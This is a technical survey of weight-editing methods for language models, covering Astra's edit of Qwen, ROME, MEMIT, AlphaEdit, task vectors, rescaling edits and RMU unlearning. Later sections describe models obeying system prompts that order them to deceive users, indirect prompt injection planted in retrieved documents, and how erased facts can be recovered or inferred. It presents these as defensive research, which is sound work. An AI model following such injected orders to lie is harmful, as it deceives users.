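People can easily disagree about what to call such an edit, as a case from November 2026 shows. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradient training. Qwen tends to repeat the same reasoning until it reaches the token limit. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that the share of answers hitting the token limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1% and that accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 21.0% to 62.3%.

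Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, works through the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning, and took the normalised difference between their average activations as the loop direction v. Astra then edited columns of the MLP output matrices in layers 15 and 19, where column wⱼ is the value vector of neuron j:

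wⱼ → wⱼ − α(v·wⱼ)v

The edit subtracts α times a column's component along the loop direction. At α = 1, this is projection and removes the component. At α = 6, a component of a becomes −5a, so the neuron pushes against looping. Astra tried several versions of the edit on training problems.

| Columns edited in each layer | Strength α | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 55% |
| All | 3 | 48% |
| All | 2 | 43% |
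| All | 1 | 33% |
| Control edit along a random direction | – | 12.5% |
| None | – | about 9% |

Removing the loop direction from the output of these two layers helped a great deal, but reversing it helped more, so the final edit does that. The edited neurons still write along the loop direction, but with the opposite sign, which counteracts whatever pushes towards looping elsewhere in the network.

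The edit seems to have removed an obstacle to mathematical skills that Qwen already had. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model already scores 44% to 52% with its long-form "thinking" mode off, which is the default setting. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

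Takehi and colleagues present the result as "weight-space programming", in which a language model works out what parts of a network compute and rewrites those parts. They predict that language models will soon optimise weights this way instead of today's training algorithms. In other experiments, Astra read the 17,253 weights of a network and, from those alone, named the game the network had learned to play.

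Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the Qwen experiment used a different technique, in which Astra wrote Python programs to examine and change the model. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, ZhiW (2026) and three colleagues at UC San Diego argue that Astra used a known steering method, which builds a direction from contrasting texts and then pushes the activations along it by an amount that depends linearly on the current activations. The prompt had also mentioned looping as a possible problem. When the San Diego group kept Astra's direction but trained the input vector u, which they call a "sensing vector", the edit worked even better.

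The algebra supports the San Diego interpretation of this edit. Astra's change to each layer has the form −βvuᵀ, where β = 6 and u equals Wᵀv except for zeros at the columns Astra left unchanged. The edit is both a weight change and steering with input-dependent strength, and no measurement of the edited model could distinguish these two descriptions. How much skill Astra showed in finding the edit is still disputed, and the experiments on small networks may still support the broader claim about reading weights.

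Astra took about 15 minutes to find the direction and 8 hours to choose the columns and strength. Barry replaced the 8-hour search with a linear program, which finds the smallest set of changes that meets a list of linear conditions. The changes had to push tokens inside a loop away from the loop direction by a set amount, and barely move tokens well before any loop. The program took a few minutes at most to solve and changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit. The edited model scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% with Astra's edit in the same test. With a direction taken from Qwen's own output instead of Astra's short texts, it scored 47.8%. The San Diego group considers Astra's synthetic texts substantially better than real output for this purpose, but the difference in Barry's test was only about four points.

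Gradient training can also produce an edit that works like steering. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained only the weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and about 140,000 of them, on Qwen's own correct answers. The changes were concentrated on the most nearly constant input in each of the first three layers. Qwen has no bias terms, so this amounts to adding a constant vector to the residual stream, and adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model worked equally well. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, the full-strength edits scored 39.5% and Astra's scored 6.7%. At 32,768 tokens, Astra's scored higher, 52.1% to about 46%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's scored 62.2%, so each must fix something the other doesn't.

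Increasing the strength of an edit, as Astra did, works only if a larger multiple of v has more of the same effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows that this can fail badly. He trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on which of four strengths he applies. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer well for one task but steer for an unrelated task when added together. A developer who has tested an edit at α = 1 therefore has to test it again at α = 6.

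## Rewriting stored associations at a chosen layer

Projection removes a direction from everything a matrix outputs, so using it to delete one phone number would probably damage other phone numbers too. The developer needs to change the matrix's output for one person without changing it for everyone else. The edit βvuᵀ therefore needs an input vector u whose dot product with the matrix's input is large for one subject and close to zero for others.

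Yao and colleagues use the name "locate-then-edit" for methods that first find the weights responsible for an association and then change them directly. The best known is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues built to test their view that the MLP output matrix acts as a key-value store.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", to find where the model recalls a fact.

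1. In the first run, the model answers "Seattle" as usual, and the researchers record every activation.
2. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about and usually loses the answer.
3. The third run has the same noise, but they restore one activation vector, at one token and one layer, to its recorded value. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, that vector carries information the answer depends on.

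The researchers repeated the third run for every token and layer, across 1,000 facts. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name regained 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token regained up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When they froze the MLP layers at their noisy values, restoring vectors in the lowest layers no longer helped, so the recovery must pass through the MLP layers above.

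This is their evidence that the lookup happens in the middle MLP layers. They conjectured that any of these layers could hold a given fact equally well, so ROME edits only one. When they tried each layer of GPT-2 XL, edits carried over to rewordings best at layer 18, close to the layers they had identified by tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, uses a software toolkit's default layer instead of repeating the tracing.

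### The ROME formula

Once the layer is chosen, ROME uses a key k for that layer's MLP output matrix W and a new value v\*. It computes the key at the last token of the subject's name and averages it over 50 short random openings, because the preceding text slightly changes the key.

ROME keeps the model's weights fixed at this stage and uses gradient descent to find v\*, a vector that makes the model give the desired answer when it replaces the matrix's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after the edit changes the stated location to Paris.

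The edited matrix must return v\* for k, and should change its outputs for all other stored keys as little as possible. If those keys are the columns of a matrix K, the change with the smallest total squared error is

ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where r = v\* − Wk and C = KKᵀ

The vector r is the difference between the desired output and the current one. C describes which input directions the other keys use, and how heavily. The model's full set of keys is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the vectors that enter W as the model processes Wikipedia text. An average works as well as a sum because any constant factor in C cancels.

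For an input x, the edit changes the output by r times (kᵀC⁻¹x)/(kᵀC⁻¹k). When x is the key k, this fraction equals 1, so the output is Wk + r = v\*. The factor C⁻¹ makes the edit less sensitive to directions that are common in ordinary text.

Take W = I, C = I and k = (1, 1), and suppose the developer wants the matrix to return nothing for this key, so v\* = (0, 0). Then r = (−1, −1), kᵀk = 2, and

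W′ = W + ΔW = [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

The edit erases k and leaves (1, −1), which is at right angles to k, unchanged. But (1, 0) overlaps k, so its output changes from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). If ordinary keys used the first coordinate more heavily, say with C = [[4, 0], [0, 1]], the output for (1, 0) would be (0.8, −0.2), much closer to the original. The output for (0, 1) would then change more, from (0, 1) to (−0.8, 0.2).

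The formula works only if C has an inverse. Yao and colleagues found that C has no inverse in OPT-13B, an open model from Meta. On one set of questions, ROME produced the target answer for 22% of edits to OPT-13B, compared with 99% for GPT-NeoX-20B.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false claims, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After each edit, the false answer scored higher than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer scored higher 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. The edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's stored location for the Space Needle does not change its answer to a question about Seattle's famous landmark, so a developer who removes a person's phone number needs to deal separately with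 prompts that give the number and ask for the name.

### Editing in batches and protecting other keys

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles thousands of facts at once. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys to edit and the columns of R their gaps. The change is

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight λ (typically 15,000) that sets how much the old associations count relative to the new ones. ROME maps the edited key exactly to its new value, whereas MEMIT compromises between old and new. In the worked example with C₀ = I, MEMIT would move the output for (1, 1) only two-thirds of the way, to (⅓, ⅓).

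MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. The first layer closes a sixth of the gap, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each step. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the questions, and its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, close to the original 27.0%. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, the corresponding figures were 21.0% and 0.9%.

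Some keys may be too important for their outputs to change at all. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the edit to input directions orthogonal to these protected keys. It computes a projection P that sends every protected key to zero and replaces the weight change ΔW with ΔW·P, so the edited matrix returns the same output as before for those keys.

In the worked example, protecting (1, 0) means that the edit can respond only to the second coordinate. The one change that still sends (1, 1) to zero gives

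W′ = [[1, −1], [0, 0]]

| Input | Original output | After ROME | With (1, 0) protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the target | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |

Protection preserves the output for (1, 0) but changes the output for (1, −1), which ROME had left alone. This side effect grows as the target gets closer to the protected keys. If k were (1, 0.1), the edit could act only through the second coordinate, 0.1, and the output for (0, 1) would jump to (−10, 0). If the developer also protected (0, 1), no edit would be possible, because the two protected keys would span the whole space.

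AlphaEdit itself is softer than this example. It takes its protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, which would normally leave no direction completely unused, so it treats directions that they barely use as free. It also penalises large changes:

ΔW = R K₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The columns of Kₚ are keys from earlier edits, which the method is designed not to disturb. The penalty adds the I in the bracket, and in the worked example it would stop the edit halfway, at (0.5, 0.5). So ROME meets the target exactly but lets other outputs change, while AlphaEdit does roughly the reverse.

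After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit made the new answer more likely than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But AlphaEdit guarantees unchanged outputs only for the protected keys, and its score on similar subjects, whose answers should not change, still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed the success rates on the original models and got 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B. The rates were only 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma 2. Protection weakened on every model they gave 5,000 edits. They suspect that the method works poorly on Gemma 2 because the model rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, while the calculation of v\* assumes that the output is added without rescaling.

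### Choosing a value when there is no right answer

The formula needs a target v\* for every edit. A correction supplies an obvious one, such as making the model say Paris instead of Seattle. An erasure doesn't, so whoever makes the edit has to choose a v\*, and each choice leaves different evidence behind.

Setting v\* to zero, as in the worked example, stops the layer from adding anything for that subject. Because the value holds many attributes, the layer would stop supplying the person's profession and nationality as well as the phone number. Other layers might still supply the number.

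A refusal is clearer to users, but it reveals that information is being withheld. If a model guesses or admits ignorance when asked about most unfamiliar names but refuses to answer about a few, anyone can try names until they find the people who asked for their data to be removed.

Redirecting a model to a neutral output avoids making it state a false fact. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, tried redirecting models from memorised passages to an end-of-text token, a redaction marker or the next-best token. These alternatives sometimes worked only because the model stopped early or repeated itself, so the researchers lowered the probability of the memorised token directly.

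An edit that lowers an answer's probability needs a stopping point. A model that had never learned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949 would pick the right year about half the time. If an edit pushes the right year's probability close to zero, anyone who knows about the edit can infer the answer from the year the model rarely picks.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested another target, the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject's name. This is a reasonable guess at what the model would output without any information about the subject. However, their method maximises the probability of that one answer, whereas a model without that information would spread probability over several. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, identify the edited subjects from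 the weight change, then use such unusually high probabilities to recognise the edited prompts. A developer could instead search for a v\* that reproduces a realistic distribution over answers, but would have to decide what that distribution should be.

### Changing what a neuron writes

ROME changes a whole matrix, but a developer can also edit individual neurons. The simplest edit sets a neuron's output to zero. Since neurons usually take part in several features, this removes useful contributions along with the unwanted one. Output vector editing, a method from Hakimi and colleagues, leaves the neuron's activation unchanged and edits the vector that the neuron writes.

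Multiplying that vector, v, by the unembedding shows how much it directly raises or lowers each token's score. The method asks for a change of δ in the score of one memorised token and no change in any other. It can't achieve this exactly, because the model in the main experiment, OLMo-7B, has about 50,000 token scores and only 4,096 dimensions to control them with. The least-squares solution is

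Δv = δ(UUᵀ)⁻¹u

where U is the unembedding, with one column per token, and u is the memorised token's column. This delivers only a fraction c of the requested change, and c depends on the token. The researchers ask for a contribution of 1 to become −20, so it actually becomes 1 − 21c. At c = 0.2, that is −3.2, and the neuron now works against the token. At c = 0.02, it is 0.58, and the neuron still promotes it. In tests that edited one position per passage, all 28 passages with c below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of those with c of at least 0.2. The full method therefore looks for positions in the passage where it expects the most suppression for the smallest weight change.

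The main test used 634 passages of 20 tokens each that OLMo-7B reproduces closely when given the preceding text. A passage counted as recoverable if any of 21 attempts, using several ways of choosing tokens, still came close to the original.

| Edit | Vector changes per passage | Passages still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Output vector editing | 5 | 24.5% |
| Output vector editing | 19 | 2.1% |
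| Setting the selected neurons to zero | 5 | 71.9% |
| Editing random neurons in the same layers | 5 | 100% |
| REVS, an earlier output-vector method | 376 | 32.0% |

Selective edits seem to work better than zeroing in this comparison, but the two kinds of edit also differ in strength. Zeroing takes a neuron's contribution from 1 to 0, while output vector editing often makes it strongly negative. Astra's edit similarly reversed the loop direction instead of removing it.

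But the five-change edit also spoiled 19.3% of the model's previously correct predictions of the same tokens in other texts, compared with 4.1% for REVS. With about 19 changes, the figure was 53.3%. Scores on general tasks hardly moved after single five-change edits, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the damage. On the three other models that Hakimi and colleagues tried, REVS left fewer passages recoverable. The researchers claim only to suppress the passages, not to remove the underlying information.

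### Editing features inside the weights

A concept such as Harry Potter consists of many facts, and removing it with a method like ROME would require listing them all. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) presents PISCES, which edits the concept's features instead. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors, so PISCES applies the autoencoder directly to those vectors.

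The method first multiplies each feature by the unembedding and keeps the features whose top or bottom tokens mostly relate to the concept, with the selection checked by hand. It then finds the neurons whose output vectors contain these features most strongly, sets the features to negative values in those vectors, and converts the result back into ordinary weights. It leaves all other neurons unchanged. Editing every neuron would do more harm, because the autoencoder makes a small error each time it reconstructs a vector.

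The tests covered eleven concepts, including golf, guns and uranium, on small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The table shows the edited models' accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's, on questions about the erased concept (lower is better) and about similar topics (higher is better).

| Method | Gemma: erased concept | Gemma: similar topics | Llama: erased concept | Llama: similar topics |
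|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 7.7 | 87.6 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 8.3 | 86.7 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 21.2 | 71.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 24.5 | 58.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 73.6 | 77.2 |

PISCES does far less damage to the model's knowledge of similar topics than the two fact editors do. On Llama, its lead over RMU is too small to mean much, although its edits held up better than RMU's when the researchers trained the edited models further. PISCES needs a good autoencoder for every MLP layer, which takes a lot of compute to train, and it can't remove a concept that the autoencoder has not captured as a feature.

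### Does finding the fact help to edit it?

Locate-then-edit methods are based on the assumption that an edit works best at the layer where the model stores the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this by tracing each of 652 facts in GPT-J and editing it at nine layers. Many facts traced to layers such as 16 to 20, far from the usual editing range. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

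Those two percentages make the point look somewhat stronger than it is, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding also held where success varied more. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points.

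This is compatible with what Meng and colleagues saw, because they compared averages over many facts, and on average both tracing and successful editing favour the early and middle layers. Hase and colleagues also accept that tracing helped to identify the last token of the subject's name as the place to edit, but tracing does not show which layer a developer should choose for a particular fact.

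Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several other layers contribute to the residual stream. Overriding the old answer is enough for a correction but may not be for an erasure, since an edit that succeeds at a layer where the fact was not stored has presumably left the fact in place. They measured erasure by the probability of the true answer, which can't distinguish a deleted fact from an overridden one. Finding the right layer could therefore still matter for the recovery standard, even if it makes no difference to the output standard.

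Later work offers some support for locating components more finely than by layer. When Hakimi and colleagues edited random neurons in the layers they had selected, almost every passage could still be recovered. However, their rule scales each edit to the neuron's existing effect on the token's score, so the edits to random neurons were probably also much weaker. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that PISCES erased concepts more thoroughly when the selected features matched them closely, with a correlation of −0.72 between match and remaining accuracy. It worked best on concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worse on uranium, which had none. Both groups chose components by the tokens they promote or suppress, whereas causal tracing is meant to find where the model carries a fact while recalling it.

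## Subtracting, rescaling and retraining weights against a target

Projection requires a direction and ROME requires a key, but a developer may have only examples of the behaviour. The developer can use these to train a copy of the model to show that behaviour, then subtract what the copy learned. They can also use them to find the weights that matter more under bad instructions than good ones, or to retrain the model's internal states directly.

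### Subtracting a task vector

To make a model less toxic, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, begin by making a copy of it more toxic. They train the copy on toxic text, then subtract the original weights θ from the copy's weights. The result is a task vector:

τ = θ_toxic − θ

Adding τ to the original weights would reproduce the toxic copy. The edit moves the weights the other way:

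θ_new = θ − λτ

λ sets the strength of the edit, and the researchers choose it by testing on held-out data. If a weight of 1.0 rises to 1.2 in the toxic copy, an edit with λ = 0.5 subtracts half of that increase from the original weight, lowering it to 0.9.

They tried this on GPT-2 Large, training it on online comments with high toxicity scores. The table shows how many of 1,000 generated texts were toxic, and the perplexity (how poorly the model predicts ordinary text from Wikipedia).

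| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic copy | 57% | 16.6 |
| Original minus the task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Original plus a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Original trained on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Original trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

Subtracting the task vector worked better than training on clean comments. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters. Gradient ascent (last row) stopped the toxicity by destroying the model.

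This is a little surprising, because gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction are closely related. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) shows that task vectors behave approximately like gradients. After one step of ordinary training with step size η, the task vector τ is exactly −η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the toxic text. Subtracting λτ then adds λη∇L, which is one step of gradient ascent. The results probably differ because of what happens after that first step. Repeated ascent recomputes the gradient after every step and increases a loss that has no upper limit, so it keeps changing the weights long after toxic text has become unlikely. A task vector comes from ordinary training, which slows down as the copy of the model learns the data, and the developer then chooses how far to move in the opposite direction.

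The subtraction only makes sense because both models start from the same weights. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change a network's behaviour, so neurons in the same position in two models trained separately from scratch generally don't correspond. Fine-tuning preserves the order. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, add that fine-tuned models usually stay close to their starting point, and that the loss tends to stay low along the straight line between them. Subtracting a task vector moves the weights past the original model, beyond the end of that line, where the loss may not stay low, so λ needs testing.

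The method reverses everything the copy learned from the toxic comments, possibly including their informal style and common topics, because it never identifies a toxic representation. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction could not effectively reduce toxicity in Llama 2 7B without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper attributes this to components that the toxic task vector shares with the task vectors of unrelated models. The paper's method compares the toxic vector with those of seven other fine-tuned models, trained on material such as physics books and instructions, and subtracts only the part unique to toxicity. This lowered toxicity while preserving accuracy on the other tasks.

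Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger (2026) introduced in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, deals with shared components by training two copies. One copy learns the unwanted behaviour and the other learns its opposite. The edit subtracts the difference between them:

θ_new = θ − λ(θ_bad − θ_good)

To make a model less flattering, for example, a developer would train one copy on flattering answers and another on frank answers to the same questions. Both copies learn the format and subject matter, so subtracting one copy's weights from the other's largely cancels those changes. Like subtracting average activations to find a direction, this keeps any accidental differences between the two sets of answers.

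### Finding weights by comparing instructions

Training copies of the model requires example answers and a lot of computation. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) choose which weights to change just by running the model on pairs of prompts. They mainly aim to stop the model from obeying instructions to lie.

They take 25 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and pair each one with an order to answer falsely and an order to answer truthfully. Consider one matrix W in the model. Its input is a vector, and the researchers call each coordinate of that vector a channel. Channel j multiplies column j of W. For each prompt, they measure the overall size of channel j's activations across all the tokens, then average over the prompts. Call the average f_j for the orders to lie and t_j for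 the orders to be truthful. The contrast is

c_j = v f_j − (1 − v) t_j, where v = r/(1 + r)

This is positive only if the channel is more than 1/r times as active under orders to lie. In the honesty experiments r is 0.37, so the threshold is about 2.7. Each weight then gets a score,

s_ij = |W_ij| c_j

and a mask M marks the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix with a 1 and the rest with a 0. The edit is

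W′ = W ⊙ (1 + αM)

where ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The strength α is negative. At α = −0.5 the marked weights shrink by half, at −1 they become zero, and below −1 they change sign.

Suppose one channel averages 6 when the model is told to lie and 1 when it is told to be truthful, while another averages 10 and 8. With v = 0.27, the first has a contrast of 0.27 × 6 − 0.73 × 1 = 0.89, and the second has a contrast of 0.27 × 10 − 0.73 × 8 = −3.14. The second channel is more active in both conditions, but the model apparently uses it for other things too. A weight of 0.5 in the first channel scores about 0.45. If that score is in the top 4%, an edit with α = −1.25 changes the weight to −0.125.

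Only 0.1% to 0.8% of the weights belong to channels with a positive contrast, and the rest of the 4% that are edited are mostly close to zero. On the main honesty test, editing only the weights with positive scores worked as well as the full edit, with 85.0% honest answers in both cases. Editing only the rest barely changed the share of honest answers.

This edit is related to the steering-like edits described earlier. If the mask covered all of column j, the result would again be W − βvuᵀ, where v is column j, u picks out channel j, and β = −α. In a follow-up study, every weight with a positive score was in an attention or MLP output matrix. The edited model therefore still computes the neuron activations and attention outputs that respond to an order to lie, but their contributions to the residual stream shrink or change sign.

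### Honesty and sexism in five models

In the main test, a system prompt instructs the model to deceive the user about a factual statement. A reply counts as honest if it agrees with the unedited model's answer to a plain question. For the second test, the researchers built a separate edit from 25 questions about gender, paired with instructions to give sexist or fair answers. The last column shows how often the models with the honesty edit complied with legitimate requests for false statements, such as lines for a character in a story.

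| Model | Honest when ordered to lie | Sexist when ordered to be | Compliance with legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% → 87.7% | 84.5% → 32.8% | 96.7% → 68.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.4% → 90.8% | 15.5% → 3.4% | 88.0% → 78.0% |
| Falcon3 3B | 80.9% → 90.8% | 50.0% → 21.6% | 82.7% → 70.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 51.1% → 72.5% | 72.4% → 48.3% | 70.7% → 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81.7% → 94.4% | 67.2% → 15.5% | 80.7% → 72.7% |
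| Average in the paper | 63.0% → 84.9% | 57.9% → 24.3% | – |

The honesty averages for OLMo don't match the rows above them, which average 62.6% and 87.2%. The paper's main honesty table lists an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, but most of the paper's appendices use one with 1 billion, and the averages seem to come from the smaller model. A separate study of model size in the paper also reports only 60.3% for the 7-billion-weight model after editing. The OLMo honesty result is therefore uncertain, though the other four models improved clearly.

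A system prompt telling the model to be honest is a much simpler defence, and it averaged 77.4%. Activation steering averaged 78.7%, and the edit averaged 6.2 points more than steering. The edit's lead over the best alternative for each model ranged from 1.7 to 8.2 points, and was larger than the noise on three of the five models. Its real lead may be bigger, because people who reread a sample of the replies found that the automatic grader had overrated the honesty of steered and prompted models by 25 to 28 points, but had not overrated the edited ones. However, there were only four raters, and the sample deliberately included many replies that were hard to grade.

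The edit's lead over prompting doesn't grow with model size. Before the edit, Qwen2.5 32B obeyed most orders to lie. The edit raised its honesty by 75.5 points, but a system prompt asking for honesty raised it to 99.0%. On the 32-billion-weight OLMo model, honesty reached 82.8% with the prompt and 69.8% with the edit. On a second set of questions with orders to lie, the same model reached 52.7% with the edit and 28.6% with the prompt. The edit is most useful when someone other than the developer writes the system prompt, because the developer then can't rely on an honesty instruction staying in it.

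Prompting also came closest to matching the edit in the sexism test. A system prompt asking for fair answers lowered the average rate of sexist answers to 30.2%, compared with 24.3% for the edit and 11.9% for the two together. On Llama, the edit alone failed on 38 of 116 questions and the prompt alone on 44, but they had only 19 of these failures in common, which helps explain why the combination works so well. Combining the honesty edit with an honest system prompt on Llama brought no such benefit.

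### What the rescaling edit removes

The honesty edit makes a model less likely to obey orders to state something false, but it doesn't make the model more honest in general. The edit made almost no difference on test prompts that give the model a reason to lie without ordering it to.

The edit doesn't seem to depend on a representation of deception either. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built one version from prompts asking for a wrong answer in a fictional story, and another from prompts asking for the kind of wrong answer a confused person might give. These reduced lying by 22.2 and 18.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a version built from explicit orders to lie. A control built from rewordings of the truthful prompts had no effect.

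On Llama, the edit against sexism raised honesty under orders to lie from 37.9% to 74.7%, even though none of the prompts used to make it mentioned lying. The researchers conclude that both edits partly remove a shared mechanism that the model uses to follow orders to produce content it otherwise wouldn't. Removing one kind of obedience may therefore remove others too.

The important weights seem to act while the model reads the order, before it starts to write, which fits this explanation. On three of the models, editing only about the first half of the layers recovered 95% of the benefit. Edits built from activations on the answer, instead of on the prompt, achieved at most a fifth of the benefit.

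### The costs of weakening obedience

Compliance with legitimate requests for false statements fell by 8 to 29 points on four of the five models. The edited models usually corrected the false claim and rarely refused the request. A correction is unhelpful if a user has asked for a role-play with a character who believes the earth is flat. Llama's compliance with role-play requests fell from 98% to 54%.

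The sexism edit raised perplexity to between 1.04 and 1.14 times its original value, and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Perplexity stayed in that range partly because the researchers rejected any setting that raised it above 1.15 times the original on their validation text. Some models had larger drops in following harmless style instructions, such as writing like a pirate. Llama followed 95.8% of them before the edit and 79.2% after, and Qwen went from 87.5% to 66.7%, although the test had only 24 instructions, so each one is worth about four points. The honesty edit did similar damage, lowering the average score on a test of format instructions by 6.2 points and Phi's score by 12.

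How well the edit carries over depends on the form of the conversation. In a study of four models, researchers built edits from one prompt format and tested them on others. When the order to lie came in a single message or system prompt, the edit raised average honesty from 65.3% to 95.8%, while steering at one layer raised it to 83.4%. Results were less consistent in conversations where the model had already given a false answer. There, the edit raised honesty from 21.4% to 90.3% in Llama and from 60.7% to 86.5% in Qwen2.5 7B, but lowered it from 68.0% to 66.2% in Phi and from 58.4% to 51.3% in Falcon.

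Some test prompts put the order to lie in a retrieved document, as an attacker would in an indirect prompt injection. There, models with the edit were honest 7.2 points more often on average than models with the best rival defence, chosen in advance for each model. The gain over having no defence varied widely in a further test of four models:

| Model | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9% | 86.8% |
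| Phi-4-mini | 59.8% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.5% | 71.0% |

These results cover only instructions to lie. The method does not distinguish instructions in a document from those given by a user, so the edit makes the model less likely to follow either.

Building an edit for an 8-billion-weight model takes less than two minutes, but choosing the settings takes much longer because it involved generating about 22,000 test answers per model. On Llama, changing the setting r alone moved honesty between 65% and 94%. The edit also depends on the questions used to build it. Two edits built from different sets of 25 questions shared only about half of their positive-scoring weights.

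### RMU: pushing activations towards a random vector

In rescaling, the developer changes existing weights by a formula and then checks the result. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) instead trains the weights until the activations on a chosen topic reach a target the developer has set. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU, along with 4,157 multiple-choice questions that test for knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack.

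RMU uses two sets of text: a forget set on the hazardous topic and a retain set of ordinary text. Let h(x) be the activation at a chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀(x) the activation at the same layer of the original. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the loss as

L = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + β‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

Here u is a random vector of length one, fixed before training, and c sets the length of the target vector. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards c·u, and the second keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. The weight β balances the two.

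Suppose two hazardous passages have activations (3, 1) and (1, 4), and c·u is (6, 8). Training pushes both activations towards (6, 8). If training fully succeeded, both passages would produce the same vector, so neither the layers above nor a linear probe at that layer could distinguish them. The model would also have little information for predicting the next words, which helps explain why models trained this way often write gibberish on the erased topic.

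The model still has to detect the topic, because it must map hazardous text to c·u and leave other text alone. Li and colleagues found that training only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough. The other layers' weights therefore still contain whatever they stored about the topic, and further training might make it usable again.

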